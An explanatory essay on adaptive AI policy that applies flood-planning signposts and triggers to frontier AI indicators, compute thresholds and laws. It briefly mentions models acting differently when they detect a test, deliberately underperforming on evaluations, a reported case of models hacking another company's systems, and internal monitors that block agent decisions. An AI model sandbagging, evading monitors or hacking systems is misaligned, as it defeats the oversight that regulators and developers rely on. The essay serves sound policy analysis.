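# Signposts, trigger points and lead time in adaptive AI policy

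## What signposts, triggers and lead time are

Adaptive policy is a way of making rules for something whose future nobody can forecast with confidence. Its designers state from the start what they will monitor (the signpost), which reading will start a change (the trigger), and what that change will be. The lead time is the time from that reading until the change works. Planners built the method for armies, airports and flood defences. Since 2023 some researchers have proposed it for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. With frontier AI, governments face a choice between imposing costly rules for dangers that may never arise and waiting for proof that may come too late.

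A trigger is a middle option between the two, because a government can put off the expensive part of a policy and still know what conditions will make it act. This works only if the trigger is met early enough to leave time for the action. Planners have misjudged that timing even for a river.

### Deep uncertainty and the single forecast

Most plans rest on a forecast. Analysts extend current trends to one most likely future and choose the plan that does best in it, or they pick a few scenarios and look for a plan that does acceptably in all of them. Walker (2014) argues in *Adapt or Perish* that a plan tuned to one future can fail if events depart slightly from it, and that even a few well-made scenarios leave out most of what could happen.

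Walker, a policy analyst at Delft University of Technology, is concerned with decisions under deep uncertainty, where analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, how to model the system, what probabilities to assign to its key quantities, or how to value its outcomes. He ranks this as the deepest of four levels of uncertainty, at which "we know only that we do not know". At the shallower levels, an analyst can put a confidence interval around a forecast, or can at least list the plausible futures without saying how likely each one is.

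According to Walker, more research before the decision does not remove this sort of uncertainty, but time reduces it. The case for adaptive planning depends on this. If planners will learn over the coming years which future they face, they can do what is cheap or urgent now and make the rest depend on what they learn.

Where harm comes without warning, or the warning is shorter than the time a response takes, a signpost cannot help officials prevent the damage. One of the three other responses to deep uncertainty that Walker lists is then the better policy: planning for the worst case, making sure the system can recover quickly from whatever happens, or choosing one fixed plan that does acceptably across as many futures as possible.

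### From Army doctrine to river deltas

Signposts entered planning through the United States Army. Its training command ran an exercise called Army 21 to develop doctrine for up to thirty years ahead, at first by projecting trends. When the Cold War ended, those trends lost much of their value. Researchers at RAND, a nonprofit that worked for the Army, instead began by asking what the current plan took for granted.

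*Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) sets out a five-step method. The planner identifies the assumptions whose failure would force a significant change of plan, works out which of them could fail within the planning period, and defines signposts for those. The planner then defines shaping actions, to prevent an assumption from failing (or to make it fail, if that would be welcome), and hedging actions, to prepare the organisation in case it fails anyway. RAND's *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002), a summary of Dewar's later book, explains that the method starts with assumptions because unwelcome surprises often come from an assumption that the leadership had forgotten it was making.

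Dewar and colleagues defined a signpost in 1993 as "an event or threshold that clearly indicates the changing vulnerability of an assumption". They noted that a signpost can fail because the indication is ambiguous or because somebody has arranged it to mislead. Military planners naturally worry about such deception. The flood literature leaves it out, but AI policy has to take it into account.

That definition still combined what to watch with the level it must reach. Walker, Rahman and Cave separated the two in 2001, in the first outline of what Walker now calls Dynamic Adaptive Planning. In Walker's 2014 account, signposts specify the information that planners should monitor, and triggers are the critical levels or events at which they should act. The separation is useful because people can agree on what to count and still disagree about what number should trigger action.

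In Walker's scheme, planners also prepare the response before any trigger point is reached. They carry out the studies and engineering design, arrange political and financial support, and keep the results ready for use. Each month of work done in advance shortens the lead time by a month.

Haasnoot and colleagues built on Walker's scheme in 2013 with Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways, which grew out of work at the Dutch research institute Deltares. Walker's scheme attaches contingencies to a basic plan, whereas everything in a pathways plan is provisional. Planners draw the plan like a metro map, with each option as a line that ends where the option no longer meets its objectives. They must switch to another option before that point.

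Lawrence, Bell and colleagues (2020), in *Supporting decision making through adaptive tools in a changing climate*, turned this into guidance for New Zealand's councils. They put three marks on each line. At the first, an early signal, the council starts reviewing its plan. At the second, the trigger, it commits to the next option. The response must already be working by the third, the danger level at the end of the line. Climate planners call this level an adaptation threshold, a limit or a tipping point.

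Their list of what goes into lead time includes talks with the community, design, costing, funding, changes to land-use plans, consents and hearings, the purchase of land and, last, construction. The whole process may take a few years for adding sand to a beach and several decades for moving a settlement back from the shore.

### The Thames plan in numbers

Since 2012 the Environment Agency, the public body that manages flood risk in England, has run a plan for the tidal Thames that extends to the end of the century. The defences include 330 km of walls and embankments and the Thames Barrier, a row of gates across the river in east London that the agency closes against storm tides and unusually high tides. The agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), a review of the plan's first decade, lists ten indicators, from sea level and river flows to public attitudes. The agency checks the estuary against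 its projections every five years and revises the whole plan every ten.

Three of the planned works illustrate the method. The danger levels below come from the London Climate Change Partnership's *An adaptation pathway in action* (2021), and the dates come from the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*. Heights are in metres above the British reference level, and an "extreme water level" is one with a 0.1% chance of occurring in any year.

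| Works | What the agency measures | Danger level | Finish by, 2012 plan | Finish by, 2023 plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise defences downstream of the barrier | Extreme water level at Southend | 5.24 m | 2040 | 2040 |
| Raise defences upstream of the barrier | Barrier closures a year, on average | 50 | 2065 | 2050 |
| Upgrade or replace the barrier | Extreme water level at the barrier | 6.5 m | 2070 | 2070 |

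The limit is 50 closures because engineers would have too little time to keep the barrier reliable if it shut more often. The levels in the third column of such a plan and the figures in the fourth mark the point by which the work must be complete, so they are not triggers for starting it. If an agency waited for the fiftieth closure before it began to raise the walls, it would start building in the year when it should have finished.

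The agency decides when to start work by projecting when the water will reach the danger level and counting back by the time it needs. In the Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier*, the existing barrier stops giving the required protection in about 2070. Because design and construction take many years, the agency must choose among seven options by 2040, which is a lead time of thirty years. Until it chooses, it needs rights to the land for all seven.

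The thirty-year lead time can also be expressed as a rise in water level. Sea level at Southend rose by 3.6 mm a year between 1990 and 2018, a rate that would add about 11 cm in thirty years. The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2016) gives a working estimate of 90 cm of rise by 2100, which averages about 28 cm every thirty years, counted from 2005. If extreme levels rise as much as the mean, a trigger for the barrier would be between 11 and 28 cm below the 6.5 m mark.

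The number of closures shows the same thing, though less intuitively. According to PreventionWeb's *How protected is London from flooding?*, the barrier has closed six or seven times a year on average since the mid-2000s, while its builders expected two or three. That is still only about an eighth of the danger level. Brand and Haigh, in *Thames Barrier future closure numbers tool*, describe a model that simulates many possible futures of tides, surges, river flow and forecasting accuracy. Its results nevertheless led the agency to bring the upstream deadline forward by fifteen years.

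The 2023 revision also lengthened the lead times. The agency moved the decision on the barrier from 2050 to 2040 but kept 2070 as the date for a working barrier, so its allowance for planning, approval and building grew from twenty years to thirty. Downstream, it raised the time for planning alone from five years to between ten and fifteen, so work towards a 2040 deadline would have to start between 2025 and 2030, or earlier once construction time is included. The agency made both changes because it had allowed too little time for planning and approval, not because sea level was rising faster, and it had made that mistake despite nearly forty years' experience with the barrier on that river. Anyone estimating lead time in a younger field has reason to expect to underestimate it too.

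The Thames case is limited evidence for the method. It shows that an agency can monitor, admit that its dates were wrong and change them without changing the required heights. London has not yet reached any of the three danger levels, so nobody knows whether the works will be ready in time.

In one case in New Zealand's guidance, the trigger is a count of storm tides. Lawrence and colleagues set the danger level at five storm tides in ten years reaching a height that today has a 1% chance of occurring in any year. The trigger is five in ten years at a lower height, which has a 5% chance today, and the early signal uses a height with a 20% chance. Across six tide gauges and three sea-level rise scenarios, the median dates are 2030 for the signal, 2043 for the trigger and 2054 for the danger level.

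The trigger therefore comes eleven years before the danger, and the guidance acknowledges that a decade may be too short for a major change such as relocation. The real margin may be smaller, because confirming the trigger also takes time. Each date marks the start of a ten-year count, so the fifth flood, which confirms the trigger, could come as late as 2052, two years before the dangerous decade begins. The guidance suggests counting smaller, more frequent floods instead, which gives more lead time but also more false alarms.

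### The six links

Six links connect a rising danger to a working response: indicator, observation, threshold, decision, response and compliance. The flood cases show how each can fail.

1. The indicator has to move with the danger. The New Zealand team found that mean sea level varies too much from year to year to give a timely warning on its own, and counted floods instead.
2. Somebody has to make the observation, keep making it for as long as the plan runs, and pass it to the people who decide. The guidance asks councils to settle who pays for this and who keeps the memory of it as staff change.
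3. The threshold has to leave room for everything that follows.
4. A person or body with authority has to take the decision. New Zealand's councils face elections every three years and set budgets every year, and both pull attention away from a reading that matters in 2054.
5. The response has to exist in usable form, with designs, money and land. This is why the Environment Agency wants land rights before it knows which barrier it will build.
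6. Other people have to comply. Third parties maintain most of the Thames defences west of the barrier, and the agency cannot meet its deadlines without them.

The whole chain fails if any one link fails, for example if the tide gauge stopped working years ago or the council never votes the money. If each of the six links held nine times in ten, independently of the others, all six would hold only 53% of the time.

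### Proposals for AI, and what the sea makes easy

The method reached AI governance partly through modellers. *Decision-Making under Deep Uncertainty*, a 2023 series on the Effective Altruism Forum, introduces these techniques to AI governance researchers. It recommends simulating society and technology together to search for policies that perform well under many assumptions and on several objectives at once.

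Scholars of regulation reached a similar conclusion, starting from the old complaint that law lags behind technology. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026), a paper from George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center, recommends adaptive regulation as the default for new technologies, including AI. It lists four features of these technologies that affect how to regulate them: regulators know little at the outset, the technology keeps changing, outcomes may be extremely good or extremely bad, and people react to the rules.

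A recommendation at that level leaves open what to measure and at what value to act, and both are harder to decide for AI than for sea level. The most obvious difference is speed. Planners on the Thames deal with a rise of millimetres a year, whereas important measures of AI have doubled in months. If an indicator doubles every six months and a response takes two years, the indicator grows sixteenfold while the response is under way. The trigger therefore has to be set at a sixteenth of the danger level, where the reading may look harmless and the case for acting may look weak. The same indicator would grow about a thousandfold in the five years between reviews of the Thames plan.

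Public bodies can measure a tide themselves, but AI developers own the computers, the training records and many of the test results, and they would also bear much of the burden if a trigger fired. Dewar's second worry, that somebody may have arranged the indication to mislead, applies here as it never did to the Thames. A developer can also stay under a published threshold without falsifying anything, by splitting a project or choosing a different test. The George Washington paper classes this kind of circumvention as a "reactive" risk.

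The flood planners also have the advantage of being uncertain mostly about timing. They know how high the barrier is and what happens when water flows over it, so they can keep the danger level fixed and revise their estimate of when the water will reach it. AI experts still disagree about which test result, if any, would mark a comparable danger level.

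## Choosing what to watch

Any one policy depends on only a few of the hundreds of measurements that AI researchers publish. Dewar and colleagues start from the plan and work out what would have to go wrong for it to fail before asking how anybody would notice. A planner who starts from the data instead will tend to pick whichever series is easiest to get.

### From a policy to its signposts

Their method covers only assumptions whose failure would force a significant change of plan, which excludes some that seem important. The US Army's concept for future warfare assumed that the Army would fight alongside allies and that its long-range weapons would work. The concept would not have had to change if the Army fought without allies, so only the assumption about weapons counted as important.

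To find which of these assumptions could fail, planners should ask what could happen, not what will. Dewar and colleagues suggest that outsiders may be better at this than people who know the organisation. For each assumption that could fail, the planners then name something observable that would change as it weakened. Most assumptions need several signposts because they can fail in several ways. The planners also have to find someone who can monitor the signposts, and that person may work elsewhere.

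AI law mostly does not specify what to watch. *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* (Schrepel, 2025) compares eight EU digital laws, including the AI Act. About three quarters of them require some data to be collected on their own effects, but six use phrases such as "where appropriate" that make the reviews optional, and only the European Commission can start a revision. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) finds a similar gap in American, Chinese and European frameworks, which provide for change but do not specify what information would trigger it.

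Kolt and colleagues doubt that open-ended standards are a defect, because such standards leave regulators free to respond to things nobody foresaw. That is a good argument against writing every contingency into a statute, but a weaker one against naming what to monitor, since officials with discretion still need information to act on.

Chatham House, a London think tank, recommends that policymakers label their assumptions as assumptions and consider what follows if they are wrong. One they could label is that AI developers' voluntary testing is enough. Federal policy in the United States relies heavily on this assumption. President Trump rejected the idea of new rules in September 2026, Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. The assumption has at least four parts.

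1. The tests reveal a dangerous ability if a model has one. This fails if models outgrow the hardest tests, or behave differently when they detect a test. Officials could watch how many dangerous-ability tests new models max out, and how far outside testers' results differ from the developer's.
2. Developers finish testing before a model can do harm. This fails if the harm happens during training or internal use. The observables are the delay between a model's first internal use and the end of its tests, and incidents that involve unreleased models.
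3. A developer acts on a bad result even when acting is expensive. Competition could defeat this. Officials could count the releases that went ahead after a model crossed the developer's own threshold, and the revisions that loosened such thresholds.
4. Every developer able to build such a model takes part. A newcomer could break this, so officials would count the developers near the frontier that publish no test results.

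Real events are rarely easy to interpret using such a list. Ghaffary also reports that OpenAI paused some training after it found that its models had hacked the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The break-in counts against the assumption that testing comes before harm, while the pause supports the assumption that developers act on bad news. Dewar and colleagues expected such mixed evidence and advised planners to judge what collection of confirming and contrary instances would amount to a clear indication. Planners who make that judgement only after the event can interpret the evidence either way.

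### Criteria for one signpost and for a set

A list like this will contain more candidates than a government can follow. Raso, Kwakkel and colleagues (2019), in *How to evaluate a monitoring system for adaptive policies*, give criteria for choosing among them. They separate the quantity that planners care about, which they call the parameter, from the estimate that planners compute from data. The value of a single signpost is then a product:

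informativeness = relevance × observability

Relevance is how well the parameter tracks the uncertainty that the policy's success depends on. Observability is how well the estimate reveals the parameter, and it consists of accuracy (freedom from systematic error) and precision (freedom from random noise).

An AI test can be irrelevant, imprecise or inaccurate. A leaderboard that ranks chatbots by users' votes has little relevance to whether a model can run a long project unaided. A test of 50 tasks is imprecise, because a model with a true success rate of 50% will often score anywhere from 36% to 64%. If the questions were in the model's training data, the score is inaccurate, and adding more questions of the same kind will not correct it.

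Raso and colleagues tested their criteria on a hypothetical flood plan for Niamey, the capital of Niger, starting in 1985 and using real river records up to 2013. The planners accept a flood no more than once in 25 years. They can track the average of the yearly peak flows over the past 15 years, or the single highest peak of the past 25. The highest peak bears directly on whether the levees hold, but it depends on one extreme year. The average is steadier but hardly responds if floods become more variable, which can make them more dangerous.

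The average began to rise in 1997 and passed the top of its range of possible trigger values in 2012. The highest peak stayed below its own range until 2010 and exceeded it with reasonable confidence in 2012. Raso and colleagues therefore treat the average as an early warning and the peak as confirmation. AI policy faces much the same trade-off. Training compute is fairly easy to measure but far removed from any harm. Serious accidents are themselves harms, but they are too rare to show a trend in time to act.

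The set of signposts as a whole should also be complete and parsimonious. A complete set tracks every uncertainty that could defeat the policy, but one signpost can cover several uncertainties that call for the same response. If the only response to heavier rain and to paved-over land is a higher levee, planners can measure the river without determining which of the two made it rise. Likewise, a government that would respond to any jump in AI ability by requiring independent tests does not need to know whether more compute or better algorithms produced it. It does need a separate signpost for the spread of open models, whose developers publish the weights (the stored numbers needed to run a copy), because no security rule can protect weights that are already public.

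Parsimony means using as few signposts as completeness allows. Extra ones take effort, and Raso and colleagues warn that signposts that depend on each other give an "illusory sense of confirmation". Scores on three coding tests built from similar tasks will rise together whenever developers train on such tasks, and a minister may mistake this for three separate pieces of evidence. Raso and colleagues make an exception for an extra signpost that might pick up something none of the planners' hypotheses can explain.

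Raso and colleagues also describe "synergic" signposts, which planners have to read together. Heavier rain or harder ground may be harmless alone, but together they flood the city. In AI, the share of research done by machines and people's ability to check it may form such a pair. OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that it could not assume safety work would keep pace, and that more capable systems can become harder to monitor.

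### Five families of indicator

The available AI indicators fall into five families. The ratings below are judgements, and each compares a family with the other four.

| Family | How early it moves | How noisy it is | Who holds the data | How easily developers can game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs (compute, spending) | Earliest, often before a model exists | Low as a count, high as a guide to ability | Developers, chip makers and cloud companies | Moderately, by splitting a project or shifting work to stages the rule leaves out |
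| Tested capability | Once a model exists, often before its release | Moderate, and worse near the top of a test's range | Developers and testers they admit; anyone with access after release | Fairly easily, by training for the test or testing weakly |
| Automation of AI research | Before the models that it helps to build | Unknown, since definitions are new | Developers | Easily, since developers define and rate the tasks |
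| Incidents | Late, at or after the first harm | High, because they are rare and reporting is patchy | Developers, victims, sometimes the press | Easily, by silence, unless victims can report too |
| Spread to open models | Late for the frontier, earlier for misuse by the wider public | Moderate | Anyone who downloads the model | With difficulty, since outsiders can repeat the test |

No family of indicators does well in every column, and the table does not show that early indicators give officials little new information when they rise as expected. *AI in 2030*, a study by the research institute Epoch AI, argues that compute and investment can feasibly keep growing exponentially until 2030. Officials would learn more from a departure from that trend, and the study names substantial automation of research as one possible cause.

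A law that names a specific AI test may soon need to name another, because models can quickly reach the top score. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that, within months, models max out evaluations that were meant to stay hard for years. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives the example of CORE-Bench, in which a model must rerun a published study from its code and data. Success rose from roughly 20% in 2024 to the top of the scale fifteen months later.

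The lead of closed models over open ones can grow as well as shrink. According to Stanford HAI, the best closed model led the best open one by 0.5% in August 2024 and by 3.3% in March 2026. For planning, officials would do better to track how many months open models take to match a given closed model than to track a percentage lead, because that delay is roughly how long controls on the closed model can keep its capabilities from spreading.

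### Automation of AI research as an indicator

If AI systems take over the work of improving AI, progress could speed up, and every lead time based on past trends would be too long. Anthropic argues that public benchmarks cannot show whether this is happening, and that the evidence has to come from inside the companies. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that benchmarks may not reflect how much work companies hand over to AI, or whether safety research and human oversight keep up.

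In September 2026 Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index for its own work. The index uses a scale that Epoch AI developed and Raj describes in *AI is now building AI*. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human in the loop. At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

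Anthropic's model, Claude, led under 1% of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none that Anthropic measured was at AL5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that at AL5, AI would find a problem, decide what to do about it, and build, test and deploy the solution without human involvement.

A rise from 1% to 26% in six months is a doubling every five or six weeks. That rate is a poor basis for extrapolation, because two more doublings would put the share above 100% and the pace may partly reflect where the line between levels falls. At least 64% of the work is at AL3, one step below "leads", so a modest improvement in Claude could move many tasks across the line at once, and the index could jump even if the underlying ability grew smoothly.

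According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its records of July 2026 and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude investigated how much AI contributed to the tasks, and a separate Claude grader assigned the contribution levels. If the 26% were a simple share of 378 randomly drawn categories, chance alone would shift it by about four points either way, much less than the rise. Systematic error is a larger worry, because a model that misjudges its own contribution would do so in every category. The kinds of work will also change, and once Anthropic updates the list of categories, the index will reflect changes in the list as well as changes in automation.

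Anthropic published oversight figures alongside the index. About 30,000 AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) were working at any time in August on its most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor blocked about 21,000 of the billion agent decisions that Anthropic analysed, or one in 47,000. A second monitor flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, of which roughly 50 reach a human. A low rate of blocking could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses decisions it should block, which is the ambiguity Dewar and colleagues feared.

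OpenAI reports different measures, including productivity, the speed of experiments, the use of coding agents, and how often people have to intervene in tasks of various lengths, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026). Officials therefore cannot compare the two companies directly. The paper also notes that neither company has proposed a value at which its figures would trigger limits. Chan and colleagues suggest tracking how many defects slip through and how long people take to find them, but they acknowledge that these measures lag.

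IFP, a Washington think tank, proposes thresholds for particular automated research activities that are likely to pose severe risks. But a developer could stay below such a threshold by having an employee approve each step, because the work would count as AL3 whether or not the employee understood it.

Outside checks would help, and they need access to private records. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report on automated research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* draws on Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions and on five passages missing from the public version. Ghaffary reports that Anthropic also plans to embed outside evaluators with access similar to its own staff's.

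### When any signal is enough, and when all must agree

A government with several imperfect indicators has to decide how to combine them. Suppose it has two, with invented error rates. The false-alarm rate is the chance that an indicator fires in a period when no action is needed, and the missed-alarm rate is the chance that it doesn't fire, or fires too late, when action is needed.

| Rule | False alarms | Missed alarms |
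|---|---|---|
| Indicator A alone | 10% | 30% |
| Indicator B alone | 20% | 20% |
| Act if any one fires | 28% | 6% |
| Act only if all fire | 2% | 44% |

Under the "any" rule, the government misses the danger only if both indicators miss it, which happens 0.3 × 0.2 = 6% of the time. Either indicator can cause a false alarm, so the false alarm rate is 1 − (0.9 × 0.8) = 28%. Under the "all" rule, a false alarm requires both indicators to be wrong, which lowers the rate to 0.1 × 0.2 = 2%. But the government now misses the danger if either indicator misses it, which happens 1 − (0.7 × 0.8) = 44% of the time.

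These products hold only if the errors are independent. If the errors overlap as much as the rates allow, the "any" rule performs like indicator B alone and the "all" rule like indicator A alone, so the government gains nothing by combining them. Strong overlap could realistically occur in AI, because one company may run both tests with the same weak tools, or a model may deliberately underperform on both. An indicator from another family, with another organisation holding the data, is therefore more useful than a second test of the same kind.

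The better rule depends on how much harm each error does and how likely the danger is. If there is a 10% chance that action is needed, the "any" rule has the lower expected harm once a missed alarm does more than about six times as much harm as a false one. Kolt and colleagues argue that this is often true of risks that spread quickly, because the harm from delay multiplies while the harm from acting early only adds up. That favours the "any" rule for cheap, reversible steps such as hiring testers. The "all" rule is easier to defend for an expensive duty, though the government then has to wait for the slowest indicator. The government can also use both rules in sequence, as the Niger signposts suggest, by preparing when the first indicator signals danger and committing once the others confirm it.

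Synergic signposts are different because they indicate danger only in combination. If the danger is high automation combined with weak oversight, a response is needed only when both readings are bad, so it is correct to require both.

### The month-long project

A government might want two protections in force before AI can carry out month-long projects alone: independent testing of frontier models, and security strong enough to stop thieves from copying the models' weights. A month is about 167 working hours, a twelfth of a 2,000-hour year. This danger level is illustrative. No evidence shows that serious harm begins at 167 hours, and a government could argue for a week or a year instead.

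Its advantage is that it has a matching indicator, the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. Anthropic cites METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's models, could work for at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. Going from 16 hours to 167 would take about a tenfold increase, or 3.4 doublings. Fewer doublings remain if that model's true horizon was longer than 16 hours or if later models have extended it.

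The plan assumes that both protections will be working before any model reaches a time horizon of 167 hours. That assumption could fail if AI improves faster than expected, or if the government prepares more slowly, as the Environment Agency found on the Thames. The government should therefore track its own progress as a signpost, for instance how many qualified testers it has and whether the security rules have been drafted. It should also track the time horizon itself, how far open models lag, and the automation of AI research, which could shorten the doubling time.

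The success rate needs to be chosen as carefully as the task length. A model with a 50% horizon of 167 hours would still fail at half of its month-long projects. That may be too unreliable for a business that needs one project done properly, but it would be enough for a group that can run a hundred copies and keep the attempts that work. A government worried about such a group might want its protections in place at a lower success rate, which a model would reach sooner.

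## Training compute and money as triggers

Nobody can measure a model's time horizon until the model exists. Most legislators who have written rules for frontier AI have therefore used training compute as a trigger, since developers know it earlier. Some add a financial threshold, based on either the cost of that compute or the company's revenue.

### Counting the operations

Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model, whereas a chip's speed is the number of operations it performs per second. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, explain that a developer can calculate training compute from the model's design or infer it from hardware use. For language models, the usual rule of thumb is six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. Training a model with 500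 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^25 operations.

Chip speed provides a check on that figure. One Nvidia A100 performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its rated speed, so a run of 10^26 operations would take 20,000 A100s six months. In practice it would take longer, because chips rarely reach their rated speed.

A developer has to settle how much compute and money a training run will need before it begins, since it must reserve the chips and find the money, but forecasts of what a model will be able to do are still unreliable. If training takes four months and testing another two, a trigger based on the planned size of the run fires six months before one based on the test results. Two laws use this lead time. The EU AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks if a model crosses the Act's compute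 threshold or is going to. California's law applies to anyone who has started training a model and intends to use the amount of compute stated in the law.

Proposals and laws differ on which stages of training count towards a compute threshold. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the first and largest stage, because later stages usually added about 1% to the total and developers repeat them often. The EU and California include the later stages. Including them makes more sense now that developers have moved more of their compute into reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes.

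*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) lists other cases that the rules left open. Some models contain many specialised parts and use only a few at a time, so a developer could count all the parts or only the active ones. A developer can also train a small model on the output of a large one without counting the large one's compute.

Compute triggers are also hard to apply when one company adapts another's model. An article in Lawfare gives the example of Airbnb, which makes heavy use of Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba. If California counts the compute from the original training run as well as any later fine-tuning, Airbnb might become a frontier developer by adapting a large enough Qwen model for customer service. But counting only the compute that each company uses itself could let a company offer a model near the frontier by adapting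 someone else's, and escape most of the law.

### What each threshold switches on

The table covers two laws and one bill. The EU entries follow Heim and Koessler's account of the AI Act. The California entries come from AGORA's archived copy of Senate Bill 53, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), and the last row comes from the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026).

| Rule | Compute test | Revenue test | Main duties |
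|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 operations | None | Notify the Commission, test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, secure the model, report serious incidents |
| SB 53, every frontier developer | More than 10^26 operations | None | Publish a basic report with each new model, report critical safety incidents |
| SB 53, large frontier developers | More than 10^26 operations | Over $500 million for the whole company in the previous calendar year | The duties above, plus publish and follow a safety framework, publish summaries of risk assessments, report on risks from internal use |
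| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Compute worth over $100 million at US cloud prices | At least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year | Keep the ability to stop the system, report incidents within 15 days |

The European threshold creates only a presumption of systemic risk. The developer of a model above it can argue that the model poses no such risk, and the Commission can apply the rules to a model below it on other grounds, such as its number of users. California has neither provision.

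*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) reports that New York and Illinois have followed California. New York's RAISE Act originally used compute cost as a trigger. The amended act uses California's two thresholds, 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, to trigger requirements for published safety plans and incident reports. Illinois' SB 315 adds yearly independent audits from 2028, according to Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie. California's legislators had dropped a similar audit requirement from SB 53 to win over opponents.

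The Kill Switch bill is still a proposal. In late November 2026 it was before the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026).

### What the money tests add

A revenue test spares small companies, but it depends on past revenue. In California, a laboratory with billions from investors and no sales isn't a large frontier developer, however big its training run, though it must still meet the state's lighter duties.

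The Kill Switch bill has a worse version of this problem because it counts revenue from the system itself. Suppose a developer releases a new system in March 2027 and earns $2 billion from it by December. The bill would not cover that system until January 2028, by which time the developer may well have replaced it. Officials could reduce this delay by treating successive versions as one technology. They would still have no power over a system the company hasn't offered to anyone else, and Broadband Breakfast points out that the model behind the Hugging Face break-in was unreleased.

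The coverage of a cost test changes as chips improve. Heim and Koessler put the computing for a run of 10^26 operations at about $70 million in 2024, and they cite an estimate that the computing a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years. At those rates, $100 million bought about 1.4 × 10^26 operations in 2024 and about twice as many in 2026. A fixed dollar threshold therefore exempts larger runs over time, whereas a fixed threshold in operations starts to cover developers with smaller budgets. The bill also leaves open which year's price applies. If officials used the current price each year, a system that cost $110 million to train would drop out of coverage a year later, even though the system had not changed.

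### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler's case for compute rests on three correlations. More compute tends to reduce a model's prediction errors, fewer errors tend to bring more ability, and more ability tends to bring more risk. They admit that each correlation is loose and that compute is a very crude proxy for risk. They would therefore use it only to pick out the few models that deserve a closer look. They argue that tests of ability should then determine which safeguards a model needs, and that a developer whose model proves harmless should be able to drop its precautions.

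Training compute is a better filter than the alternatives. A developer can deliberately get a low score on an ability test and still have a strong model, but training with less compute, using the same methods, produces a weaker one. A cloud company can also confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing the model's design. EU law already filters online platforms by size, requiring those with at least 45 million monthly users to assess the risks they pose.

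The consequences of a false alarm depend on what the threshold triggers. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that if a duty to register catches a harmless model, the result is some unnecessary paperwork. A mistaken ban would be more serious, and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues against using compute to decide whether a risky activity may go ahead.

Hooker doubts that a compute threshold selects the right models. She writes that no government that adopted a threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 operations explained why it chose that number, and that researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale. Better data and training methods also make models more capable without additional training compute. On one public leaderboard, the best score among models with at most 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years.

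Some of her evidence concerns model size, but training compute also depends on the amount of training text. She cites a model with 8 billion parameters that beats one with 176 billion, but the smaller model would use just as much compute if its developer trained it on 22 times as much text. Her example from biology is stronger. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. At least one model used six times that much compute without any obvious jump in risk, and a developer could avoid the threshold by keeping biological sequences below half of the training data.

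Both sides want other measures alongside compute, and they disagree mainly about how quickly the link between compute and ability changes. Heim and Koessler expected it to loosen gradually. They also thought that improvements made after pre-training, which might help as much as using perhaps 5 to 20 times more training compute, would not let a model skip several generations of scaling.

### A fixed threshold after two years

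Algorithmic efficiency is the rate at which better methods reduce the compute needed for a given ability. Estimates range from about threefold to about sixtyfold a year, partly because researchers disagree on which test should define "a given ability" and when in a model's development to apply it.

Suppose a government sets its threshold at 10^26 operations because that is what some worrying ability requires today.

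| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Needed after one year | Needed after two years | Time until 10^25 is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.1 years |
| Sixfold | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1.3 years |
| Sixtyfold | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 7 months |

If better training methods cut the compute needed for a given model threefold each year, then after two years a developer can build the model the threshold was meant to catch with a ninth of the threshold amount, without triggering any obligation to the government. At a sixfold yearly rate, it needs only a thirty-sixth. A richer developer that stops just short of 10^26 operations gets a model that would have taken about 9 × 10^26 operations at the start, or 3.6 × 10^27 at the sixfold rate, if the new methods work equally well at every scale.

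Cheaper chips add to the effect. The worrying model cost $70 million in computing at 2024 prices. Two years later, it would cost about $4 million at the threefold rate, $1 million at the sixfold rate and $10,000 at the sixtyfold rate. The sixtyfold rate is hard to believe for general ability at the frontier, although it may hold for a while on particular tasks.

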